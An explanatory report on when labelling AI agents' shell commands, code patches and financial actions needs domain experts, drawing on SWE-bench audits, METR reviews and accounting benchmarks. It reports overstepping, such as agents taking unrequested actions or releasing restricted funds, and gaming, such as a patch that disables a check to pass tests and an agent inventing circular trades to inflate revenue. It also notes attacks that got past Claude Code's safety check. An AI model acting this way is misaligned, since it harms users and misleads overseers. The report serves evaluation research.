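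People without a software background also approve actions they never requested, even when no shell command is involved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. One group could set standing rules in advance but mostly chose to be asked each time. In that group, about 60% of the unrequested actions went through (148 actions), and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Some participants may not have noticed that an action was unrequested, while others may have been happy to accept it.

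That ambiguity affects all approval data. Approving a command means being willing to allow it, which is different from labelling what it did or whether it broke a rule. The person approving has no result to inspect yet and usually wants to get back to work, while a rater has the whole record and is paid to read it. But the person approving often knows the machine far better than a hired rater would. So approval rates can't be used to estimate how accurate labels would be. They do give labelling projects a reason to worry about fatigue, which a project could measure by planting commands with known effects among the real ones.

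### Could a rater judge the effects instead?

When raters can't tell from a command's text what it does, a project could show them its effect. It could save a copy of the files, run the agent's commands again in a sandbox (an isolated environment where they can do no harm) and list what changed. For the `rm` command, the list might contain 214 deleted files, all inside the build folder, or most of the disk, and almost anyone could tell the difference. In the mileage run from the first section, the list would include the January and February reports, and a rater who had read the manager's request could label the breach without knowing shell commands.

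This seems a strong objection to the idea that shell commands need experts, at least for changes to local files, but it works less well elsewhere. Reading a password or uploading a file to a public website may change no local files, so the comparison would show nothing. A sandbox can't easily reproduce a company's shared database or the colleagues who rely on it. Installing one package can change thousands of files, and a new permission may appear as a single line that only a specialist understands. The replay also has to start from the same state as the original run, which is simple with a benchmark's container but often impossible with a live system.

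Giving raters a plain-language explanation is cheaper than hiring someone who knows the system. *RACONTEUR* (2024) presents a language-model tool that explains shell commands. In its user study, people with beginner, intermediate and advanced experience saw 20 malicious and 20 harmless commands with explanations from this tool and three other models. The tool helped people identify malicious commands better than the other models did, and explicit warnings could make them more alert. But malicious commands often look suspicious, whereas the `rm` command is routine cleanup that goes wrong only in certain conditions. The tool could warn that an empty variable would be disastrous, but it couldn't tell the rater whether the variable was empty unless it had access to the machine.

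Annotators who read only descriptions of tools can agree closely and still be wrong about what the tools do. In Yan's study, three annotators labelled 120 agent tools by the kind of action each performs, using only the names, descriptions and input formats that the developers provided. Their agreement was strong, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, but they never ran the tools, so a wrong description could have misled all three.

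No published test seems to have compared experts' labels with those of generalists who labelled commands from a replay or a list of changed files. The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* includes a replay, but experts read it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes to files) less often approved destructive commands without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may tend both to inspect diffs and to review commands closely.

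The closest thing to a direct test used a model rather than human raters. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic strengthened the check, mainly by giving it facts about the system, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained uncommitted work. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Human raters might benefit from the same facts, and for some commands, knowing that a repository is public could help them more than years of experience.

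Someone who knows what a command does may still not know whether the user asked for it. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions that went too far, and the check let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. An administrator can explain what overwriting the history does, but the user is better placed to say whether the request included it.

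## When does a code edit need a software developer to judge it?

Code edits are in one respect easier to judge than shell commands, because a computer can run the changed program and compare the result with what a developer expected. Programmers write these comparisons as tests, short programs that run a piece of code and report a failure if it gives the wrong result. Once someone has written a test, it can check any number of edits without a rater.

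SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, relies entirely on tests. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) that a developer resolved with a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that the project accepted. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of edits) without seeing the tests.

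OpenAI describes two groups of tests, and a patch has to pass both. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix, so they check that the problem is gone. The other tests pass both before and after the fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

Tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to check, and SWE-bench doesn't use all the tests that exist. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They ran all the projects' available test files on patches written by three coding tools. Of the patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct, 7.8% failed.

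### A patch that hides the error

One of their examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Users can switch off evaluation so that SymPy leaves expressions as written. A user reported that with evaluation off, creating the point (1, 2) stopped the program with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate was imaginary.

Before SymPy creates a point, it uses a function called `im` to get the imaginary part of each coordinate, and stops with an error if it finds one. With evaluation off, `im` returns something that Python counts as true whatever the coordinate is, so every point looks imaginary. A coding tool called CodeStory solved this by running the check only when evaluation is on. SymPy's developers kept the check and made it ask explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. With evaluation off, the three versions behave like this:

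| Version | Point (1, 2) | Point (i, 1), which has an imaginary coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Error (wrong) | Error (right) |
| CodeStory's patch | Accepted (right) | Accepted (wrong) |
| Developers' patch | Accepted (right) | Error (right) |

The benchmark's tests didn't cover the bottom right of this table, so CodeStory's patch passed. A generalist who tried the user's example would pass it too, because the error no longer appears. A developer would probably be suspicious of a patch that switches off a safety check in exactly the situation the user reported. But even with both patches to compare, Wang, Pradel and Liu had to read the definitions of `im` and `is_zero` in SymPy's code to understand the bug.

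Their tool, PatchDiff, makes such judgements easier. It has a language model write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. For SymPy, the test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, and anyone can see that CodeStory's version accepts it. PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the patches that had passed behaved differently from the developers' versions. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. The rest of the 77 could be right or wrong, since a patch that behaves differently can still be acceptable. PatchDiff also needs a developer's patch for comparison, so it can be used on a benchmark but not on a new request.

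### What else can a passing test miss?

Tests and generalists can both miss security flaws. Suppose an agent adds a search box to an online shop and builds each database query by pasting in whatever the customer types. A test search for "kettle" returns the right products, but a customer who types a fragment of database code could read other people's orders. A generalist would see a working search box, whereas most developers would recognise this well-known mistake without knowing the shop's code.

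Tests also show little about how hard the code will be to maintain. An agent could copy the same 40 lines into three files and pass every test, but the next developer to fix a bug in those lines would have to find all three copies.

Outside benchmarks there may be no independent tests, and the tests that agents write are often poor evidence that an edit works. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 50.4% of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed code did not change any tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 edits that agents made to test files and classed 80.2% as having weak or no explicit checks of the result. That percentage is approximate because an automatic classifier sorted the edits, and it matched human labels on 86.7% of a sample. A rater who sees "all tests passed" in a trajectory therefore needs to know who wrote the tests and what they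 check, and reading the tests requires a developer.

### How OpenAI validated SWE-bench's tasks in 2024

SWE-bench's tests can also reject good patches. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks to remove cases like this. They all had experience with Python and first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. They didn't have to know the projects already, but had time to familiarise themselves with the code.

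OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contain two main questions, each with a scale from 0 to 3:

| Label | Is the issue clear enough for a meaningful attempt? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, the requirements are clear | Yes |
| 1 | It has gaps, but there is a sensible reading | Most would, but some unusual ones might fail |
| 2 | It is vague, and success could mean several things | Some perfectly reasonable ones might fail |
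| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or broad, or check something else |

The developers had to explain both labels in writing. They also estimated how long a fix would take, reported any other major problem and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They had to judge the issue from its main text alone, without following links or reading the discussion below it.

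Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe label for each question, so labels of 0, 1 and 2 became a 2. It removed any task with a 2 or 3 on either question. Altogether OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, more often because of the tests than the issue text. From the remaining 540 or so, it selected 500, including as many difficult ones as possible, and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

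The developers judged tasks, not trajectories, so a task's inclusion in the set is not evidence that a patch that passes its tests is good. The main question about tests was whether they would reject correct solutions. The form had no direct question about whether they would accept a wrong patch, like the one for SymPy, though a developer who noticed this could mention it under "other major issues".

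### What did later audits find?

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. In February, OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the audited tasks were flawed, mostly in one of two ways. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

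The rate for the whole set is probably lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so about 16% of the full 500 would be flawed even if the other 362 were all sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, a blogger objected in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, after auditing 100 of its tasks with help from Claude. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let users register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another test required the program to give the wrong answer, "false", when checking whether 3 is "not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

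In OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automatic filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each of these tasks. In a separate check, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers' reviews identified 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the benchmark), and the separate check identified 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so neither count would include flawed tasks among them.

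The two routes differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' route. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Datacurve reviewed agents' attempts instead of tasks, and found that SWE-bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of them. Datacurve has an interest in that result because it has a competing benchmark, but the result is consistent with the other audits.

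### Why did three reviewers miss the flaws?

OpenAI's rule for combining labels misses a flaw only when all three reviewers overlook it. If each reviewer overlooked a flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others, all three would overlook it in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. They would all overlook it more often if they tended to make the same mistakes.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) provides good evidence that developers sometimes agreed on a wrong label. Two of the researchers reread the 2024 labels on which all three developers had agreed. They removed 148 tasks from the data on test quality, about a fifth of those whose tests all three had approved, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue didn't include. They also removed 34 tasks from the data on clarity, typically because the issue only linked to essential information.

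The order of the work may have contributed. OpenAI's instructions told the developers to get to know the original pull request before they read the issue. Someone who has just seen an error message in the solution could easily think it natural for the test to expect the same words. The developers then had to imagine how another competent programmer might solve the problem. Later auditors had real attempts to look at. The 2026 audit of Verified used o3's failures to choose its tasks, and the engineers who audited Pro could look at agents' attempts after forming their own opinion. When a patch looks right but still fails, the reviewer can go straight to the faulty test.

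Part of the difference probably comes from judgement. The boundary between labels 1 and 2, which decided whether a task stayed, depends on whether a solution is "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable". Six reviewers are also more likely than three to include one who objects.

People who knew the projects might not have done better. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a task in Django, a web framework, whose test requires a warning with exact wording that the issue doesn't give. Two coding agents explored Django's code, found other tests that also check exact wording, and concluded that the test was fair. Judging whether the test is fair requires noticing what an outsider couldn't know. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts, might miss this and reason as the agents did, because the convention is obvious to anyone who works on Django.

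### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

Maintainers have a clearer advantage when they judge patches. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had four maintainers review 296 patches by five AI models for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They decided whether to merge each patch (accept it into the project) or ask for changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

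The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure to adjust for the maintainers' strictness, so a 34% acceptance rate for a model's patches would become 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

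Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a departure from the project's standards. Other rejections were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem. These matter more for outcome labels, since they mean the tests had passed patches that a maintainer thought didn't work.

For several reasons, this may not be a good measure of what agents can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for a patch to pass. The maintainers recorded how long each review took, but METR did not publish the times.

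METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which selected tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether their tests could reject a correct solution, even if they hadn't rejected one yet. METR asked whether particular patches were correct, and its 31 weren't a random sample.

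In an earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), developers on METR's staff reviewed 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large projects they did not maintain. They used the human developers' patches for comparison and considered none of Claude's ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. No maintainer reviewed the same patches, so it is unknown how often maintainers would have agreed with the staff.

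A real merge is weaker evidence than METR's reviews, because maintainers don't always check that a patch does what it is meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 made no significant difference or made performance worse. Contributors' track records were more useful for predicting merges than the content of the pull requests. Labels that count "merged" as "correct" therefore partly measure the contributor's reputation.

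### Who has to judge what?

None of these studies had generalists, outside developers and maintainers judge the same patches, so we can only infer how to divide the work among them.

Some judgements need no developer. A generalist can check whether a web page now shows the right price, or whether the agent changed a file the user told it to leave alone. They can also use a test that someone else has written if its meaning is clear, such as one that checks whether 3 is one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. A script can repeatedly measure whether a change made the software faster, but someone has to choose a realistic workload first.

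Any competent developer should be able to judge whether a patch removes the cause of an error or only hides it, whether a test checks anything, and whether the code contains a common security mistake. They may need an hour or two with unfamiliar code, as the SymPy example suggests, but not years of experience on the project. The evidence is weakest for security, because neither of METR's studies had a separate category for it.

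Someone who knows the repository (the project's code and its history) has to judge whether a patch fits the project's conventions, whether other parts of the code rely on behaviour it changes, and whether the project would want to maintain it. That person can also judge whether a difference between the patch and what the developers would have written matters. If the label is "would this project accept the patch?", a maintainer's opinion nearly defines the right answer, although the 68% figure suggests that another maintainer, or the same one a few years later, might answer differently.

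Projects can write some of this knowledge down. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned requirements from maintainers' code reviews into tests and applied them to 303 repair tasks from 75 repositories. Many patches that worked still broke these requirements. Once a requirement has a test, maintainers no longer have to spend time checking it. But these tests cover only objections that reviewers have already raised, and a maintainer may have a new objection to a new patch.

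## When do payments, trades and bookkeeping entries need a finance professional?

Bookkeeping has a check that works a little like a software test. Accountants record every transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so if the totals differ, someone has made a mistake. As with code, passing the check doesn't prove much, because an entry can balance even if it is in the wrong month or records payment of a bill that nobody approved.

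A generalist who has the documents can usually judge whether an agent's action was authorised. This means checking that the agent was allowed to take the action and carried it out as instructed, with the right payee and amount, within any limit and written policy. Judging whether the action met professional standards often needs a professional, because it depends on the rules of the field, such as those on accounting treatment, tax, market risk or an investment's suitability for the client.

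### A refund and a software fee

Suppose a ticket seller's written policy allows refunds only within 24 hours of purchase. A customer buys a ticket at 10:00 on Monday and asks for a refund at 14:30 on Tuesday, 28.5 hours later. The agent returns the full price to her card. The payee and amount are correct, but the refund breaks the policy. A generalist can label this from the policy and the two times. The main risk is overlooking a difference in time zones, which a careful generalist can also check. If the system recorded the purchase in New York time and the request in London time, only 23.5 hours had passed and the refund was allowed.

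Suppose a company pays $12,000 on 1 January for a year of software, and its agent books the whole fee as an expense in January. The payment matches the invoice, and the entry balances. But under accrual accounting, a company records a cost in the period when it uses what it paid for, so the expense here is $1,000 a month. The unused part is an asset called a prepaid expense.

| | Agent's entry | Monthly accrual |
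|---|---:|---:|
| Expense in January | $12,000 | $1,000 |
| Prepaid expense at the end of January | $0 | $11,000 |
| Expense in each later month | $0 | $1,000 |
| Expense for the year | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The agent has overstated January's expense by $11,000. An accountant would see this at once, but a lay rater probably wouldn't, because the invoice is for $12,000, the money left the bank in January and the total for the year is right.

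The accountant also needs to know about the company, because the agent's entry could be acceptable if the company records costs when it pays them (cash accounting) or is so large that $11,000 makes no difference to its accounts. If the company has a written rule, such as "spread any annual fee above $5,000 over the months it covers", a generalist can check the entry against it. A written policy can turn some standards questions into authorisation questions, though someone with accounting knowledge has to write it.

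*APEX-Accounting*, a benchmark paper by Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), describes a similar error. In one task, an agent had to reconcile a fictional law firm's records of client cost advances, which are costs the firm pays for clients and expects to recover. The agent found a balance of zero in both sets of records and reported that they matched. But the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in the client cost advances account as an asset. The agent had not opened the document that settled how to treat these fees. A generalist who compared the two balances would probably also have approved the work.

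Authorisation can also be harder to judge than in the refund case. In another task, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission. A generalist could catch this if they knew that only the donor can lift the restriction; otherwise, an official report from a director looks like enough authority.

### What have finance professionals labelled?

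Several benchmarks use finance professionals, but mostly to judge finished work or to write the criteria for judging it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025), from the evaluation company Vals AI, tests agents on questions about companies' public filings. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects, built APEX-Accounting and an earlier benchmark for investment banking, consulting and law, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026).

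| Benchmark | Professionals | What receives a label | Time or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues) | People with at least 4 years in the occupation, 14 on average | Finished deliverables, compared with each other | 109 minutes per review; experts agreed 71% |
| Finance Agent (Bigeard and colleagues) | Experts with at least 2–3 years at large banks | Points in the final answer | 16.8 minutes for an expert to answer a question |
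| APEX-Agents (Vidgen and colleagues) | 256 bankers, consultants and lawyers, median experience 11 years | Final output, with a log of changes | 1.37 hours for an expert to do a task |
| APEX-Accounting (Benchek and colleagues) | 42 accounting experts, median experience 11 years | Final message | Experts agreed on 92.8% of criteria |

Only the GDPval time is for judging an agent's work. The Finance Agent and APEX-Agents times are for doing the task, so they can't be used to estimate how long it takes to label a run.

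In GDPval's grading, an expert from the relevant occupation reads the request and its reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional, and explains the ranking in writing. For the published results, OpenAI collected three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each output. Some experts may still have guessed from the writing style which model had produced an output.

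This design is better for finding out whether a professional would prefer the model's work than whether the work is right. An accountant could prefer a report with the $11,000 error because it was better presented or because the other report was even worse. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

The 71% agreement is also lower than it sounds. Each expert's verdict counts as 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. Agreement is one minus the difference between two experts' scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two raters who chose the winner by coin toss would reach 50%. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, about 23% of their ratings favoured the model.

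GDPval also leaves out tasks that need proprietary software or communication with other people. That probably excludes much of the work of paying suppliers and posting entries in a company's accounts.

APEX-Accounting comes closer to financial actions, because its agents have accounting software and 26 of its 160 tasks involve entering or updating transactions, bills and invoices. But every task requires a written message as its final output, and the model judge that grades the message does not receive the trajectory. An agent that described the correct entry but posted a different one could apparently get full marks. The judge in APEX-Agents does receive a log of what the agent changed. Vidgen and colleagues also counted the runs in which agents deleted files without being asked to, which takes no finance expertise, and found 36 among 30,720.

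Newer benchmarks also focus on answers and documents. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) includes questions about accounts receivable (money customers owe a company) and accounts payable (money the company owes suppliers). Agents look up these amounts in the company's systems. *FinProBench* (2026) grades complete documents such as research reports and valuation models.

There is therefore little published evidence about how well professionals label financial actions. None of the four benchmarks in the table had professionals label each payment, trade or entry in a trajectory. Some other rubrics for financial research cover the agent's steps, such as which filing it used and how it adjusted a figure, but these are research steps, not transactions.

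Among the four, the failure analysis in APEX-Accounting comes closest. Accounting experts read low-scoring runs to develop a list of failure types and checked that the agents had really made mistakes. A model then assigned types to 74 runs by the three best agents. Most failures were in reasoning, and none were in tool use. The agents often found the right documents but then applied the wrong basis, source or authority. If that is typical, checking only that the agent opened the right files and completed the right steps would miss most errors, and a rater would need to know accounting to find them.

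### Can others grade with a professional's rubric?

Instead of reading every run, a professional could write a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer must meet, and let someone else apply it. For the software fee, a criterion might be "States that the January expense is $1,000", which anyone can check. APEX-Accounting has 72 runs of each task (nine models with eight attempts each), so one rubric can replace a lot of expert reading.

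Mercor compared model judges' grades with those of human experts. For APEX-Agents, experts graded 747 criteria without seeing the judge's grades, and the judge agreed with them on 98.5%. Only 28.4% of the criteria were met, which makes chance agreement more likely, but kappa, which corrects for chance, is still about 0.96. For APEX-Accounting, three experts independently graded 1,687 criteria across 120 runs. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.857, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 97.1% of the criteria.

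These results are strong, but small errors matter more when an answer has to meet every criterion. The APEX-Accounting judge accepted 97.4% of the criteria that the experts considered met. A typical task has 10 criteria, so if the judge's mistakes were independent, it would give a perfect answer full marks only about 77% of the time (0.974¹⁰). The mistakes probably cluster in a few awkward criteria, in which case fewer perfect answers would lose marks.

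A bigger limitation is that the experts and the judge applied the same rubric. These tests therefore show that a model can apply professionals' criteria much as professionals do, but not that the criteria cover everything a professional would object to. If the rubric for the law firm's records didn't mention the $23,500, both the experts and the judge would miss it. To test the rubric itself, researchers would need to have accountants judge the same work without seeing the criteria, then compare their verdicts with the rubric scores. The tests also didn't include generalist raters, although a careful person could probably check whether an answer contains a particular amount.

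Agreement was much lower in GDPval, where experts compared whole deliverables. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gave model judges rubrics for GDPval tasks, and pairs of judges still agreed only 72.3–77.2% of the time. It is easier to agree on whether a report contains a number than on whether it is better than another report, but the tasks and measures also differ, so we can't conclude that single criteria fully explain the better results in Mercor's tests.

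A rubric also depends on who wrote it. In Finance Agent, experts wrote the questions and answers, GPT-4o drafted the rubrics from them, and Bigeard and colleagues checked the drafts. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), the current version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, has 927 expert-reviewed questions and uses three models as a jury. *Mint-Agent* (2026), which uses the Finance Agent benchmark, instructs its judge not to solve the question itself or use outside knowledge. This keeps grading consistent, but a judge that follows these instructions can't correct an expert's mistake.

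Rubrics work best in fields where questions have a single answer. To check APEX-Accounting, independent experts solved 20 tasks from scratch, and their answers conflicted with the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria. That supports using rubrics for bookkeeping, at least when the designers have tried to make sure each task has only one defensible answer.

In company valuation, by contrast, professional analysts often disagree. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared valuation models that different professional analysts had built for the same company, using one as the answer key for another. The median score across 108 comparisons was 0.33, meaning that a typical model matched only a third of the other's figures within the allowed margins. The analysts' risk-free interest rates, which they can largely observe in the market, matched in 66% of comparisons,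 but their discount rates, which depend on several judgements about the company, matched in only 13%. Even with margins four times as wide, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70. A rubric based on one analyst's valuation would therefore mark many other professionals wrong.

The GAUGE benchmark uses software to check whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For some estimates that depend on judgement, it uses ranges based on 1,001 professional valuations. When people did the same tasks, senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, so the scores seem to reflect expertise. But ranges based on common practice also reward conventional estimates, so an analyst with a good reason to disagree could lose marks.

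Even a good rubric can go out of date. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that when benchmark designers move financial questions to a new date, experts have to update them one by one. A public rubric also applies one standard to everyone, while a bank may have its own. In the software fee example, the criterion "$1,000 in January" would be wrong for a company that uses cash accounting.

### Why not wait and see what happens?

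Waiting can settle some authorisation questions. If an agent pays an invoice twice, the duplicate will appear on the bank statement, and a supplier it failed to pay will probably complain. Waiting is much less useful for judging a trade.

Suppose a trade earns $50 nine times in ten and loses $1,000 the rest of the time. On average it loses $55 (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $1,000 = −$55). A rater who waited to see whether it made money would approve this bad trade 90% of the time. The same rater would reject a sensible hedge (a trade that protects against a loss elsewhere) if it lost money, as hedges often do when that other loss doesn't happen.

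Many similar trades would eventually reveal the problem. The standard deviation of one result is $1,050 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or $315, so the standard error over n independent trades is $315/√n. The average loss of $55 would be twice the standard error after about 130 trades. That would be evidence about the strategy, but to label a single trade, somebody would still have to judge the decision from what the agent knew at the time. The odds of real trades aren't known, and the disagreement among analysts suggests that professionals would often estimate them differently.

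Profit also doesn't reflect everything a professional would check. In the United States, selling a share shortly before the owner has held it for a year can raise the tax rate on the gain. The trade still shows a profit, and people may not notice the extra tax unless they calculate the tax on a slightly later sale.

Agents can also make financial results misleading. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or net income, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part in them. In a circular trade, companies might sell the same coffee back and forth, which raises their sales even though no outside customer has bought anything. Each sale could have a matching invoice and payment, and the books would balance, so a generalist who checked the payees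 and amounts might find nothing wrong. An auditor would ask why the companies were buying back coffee they had sold.

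## Does a more qualified rater give a more reliable label?

An auditor's knowledge helps with cases like the circular coffee trades. But labels also go wrong because a rater overlooks something or because the question has no single answer, and it is less clear that a qualification helps with either.

Ideally, researchers would have generalists and domain experts label the same trajectories, then score both groups against facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the contents of a database or an error the researchers had planted. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI agents. The nearest studies concern written answers, and they mostly compare people with a model judge, which can also be wrong.

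### Comparing raters with different levels of knowledge

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied long reports that AI systems write to answer research questions. Their annotators all had advanced degrees, mostly doctorates in computer science. In the "near-expert" condition, four of them judged reports on existing questions within or close to their own field. In the "deep-expert" condition, five annotators wrote questions about subjects they knew intimately and judged the reports that answered them. The researchers measured how often a person and a model judge agreed when comparing two reports.

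| What the person judged | Near-experts agreed with the model | Deep experts agreed with the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the question | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations support the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that depth of expertise has a significant effect, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The numbers come from 60 comparisons in one condition and 75 in the other, so the standard error of each difference is about 8 or 9 percentage points. The two groups also judged different questions, and the researchers replaced one of the report-writing systems between conditions.

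In a follow-up, the annotators looked again at cases where the model had disagreed with them about relevance. They could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective and accept the model's as a reasonable alternative. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts more often switched, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective.

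*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found a clearer gap between lay people and experts. Lay users agreed with a model judge 80% of the time on answers about diet and mental health, significantly more often than subject experts did. Without an independent check on the answers, we can't tell whether the experts noticed mistakes that the model and the lay users missed or just had stronger preferences. Either way, a project that tests its model judge against lay raters may overestimate how often the judge would agree with experts.

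Crowd workers also disagreed a lot with one another in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), where 468 of them assessed 900 replies from AI assistants. Krippendorff's alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, compared with 0.58 between a model judge and the workers' average. The researchers tended to side with the model when they inspected cases where it differed from the workers. They suggested that the workers may have had too little knowledge or spent too little time. The study doesn't show whether the task needed expert raters or more time per reply.

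These results apply only partly to agents, because an agent's command or payment may have effects that only a specialist would think to check. Expertise could therefore matter more for trajectories than these studies suggest.

### How 22 computer science students disagreed

*LongRCA Bench* had no lay raters, but it shows how much people with relevant training can disagree. Its raters were 22 students. For each failed run, they received the task, the full record and the automatic evaluator's result. They had to name the role responsible, such as the agent that plans or the one that runs commands, identify the root cause and cite evidence for it. The root cause was defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. Half of the runs in the final benchmark have at least 145 steps. A language model summarised the activity in each record to help the students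 navigate it, but didn't suggest causes.

Of the 1,041 runs in the main round, 747 received one label and 294 received two or three, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare. The students blamed the same role in about two thirds of the pairs, but often chose steps far apart.

| Pairs of labels | Number | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 steps apart | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
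| All | 310 | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
| Same role blamed | 205 | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Different roles blamed | 105 | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% |

When students chose different steps, the steps were usually more than 20 apart, so the students had probably found different errors rather than disagreed about where one error began. Still, two people guessing would almost never pick the same step out of 145, so 40.3% agreement is far above chance.

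Chance inflates the agreement on roles because each run has only a few of them. If the students blamed roles in about the same proportions as the final labels, they would match those labels by chance roughly 30% of the time. Correcting for that gives a kappa of about 0.5.

Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final check covered every run. The team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because the cause remained ambiguous. Agreement is unknown for the 747 runs with one label. If they resemble the others, a second student would have chosen a different step in about 60% of them.

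Labels this uncertain can still be useful for comparing methods. The researchers scored six automatic methods for finding the root cause on the 294 runs. They repeated the scoring 10,000 times, each time using a randomly chosen student's label for each run. The same method ranked first at finding the exact step every time.

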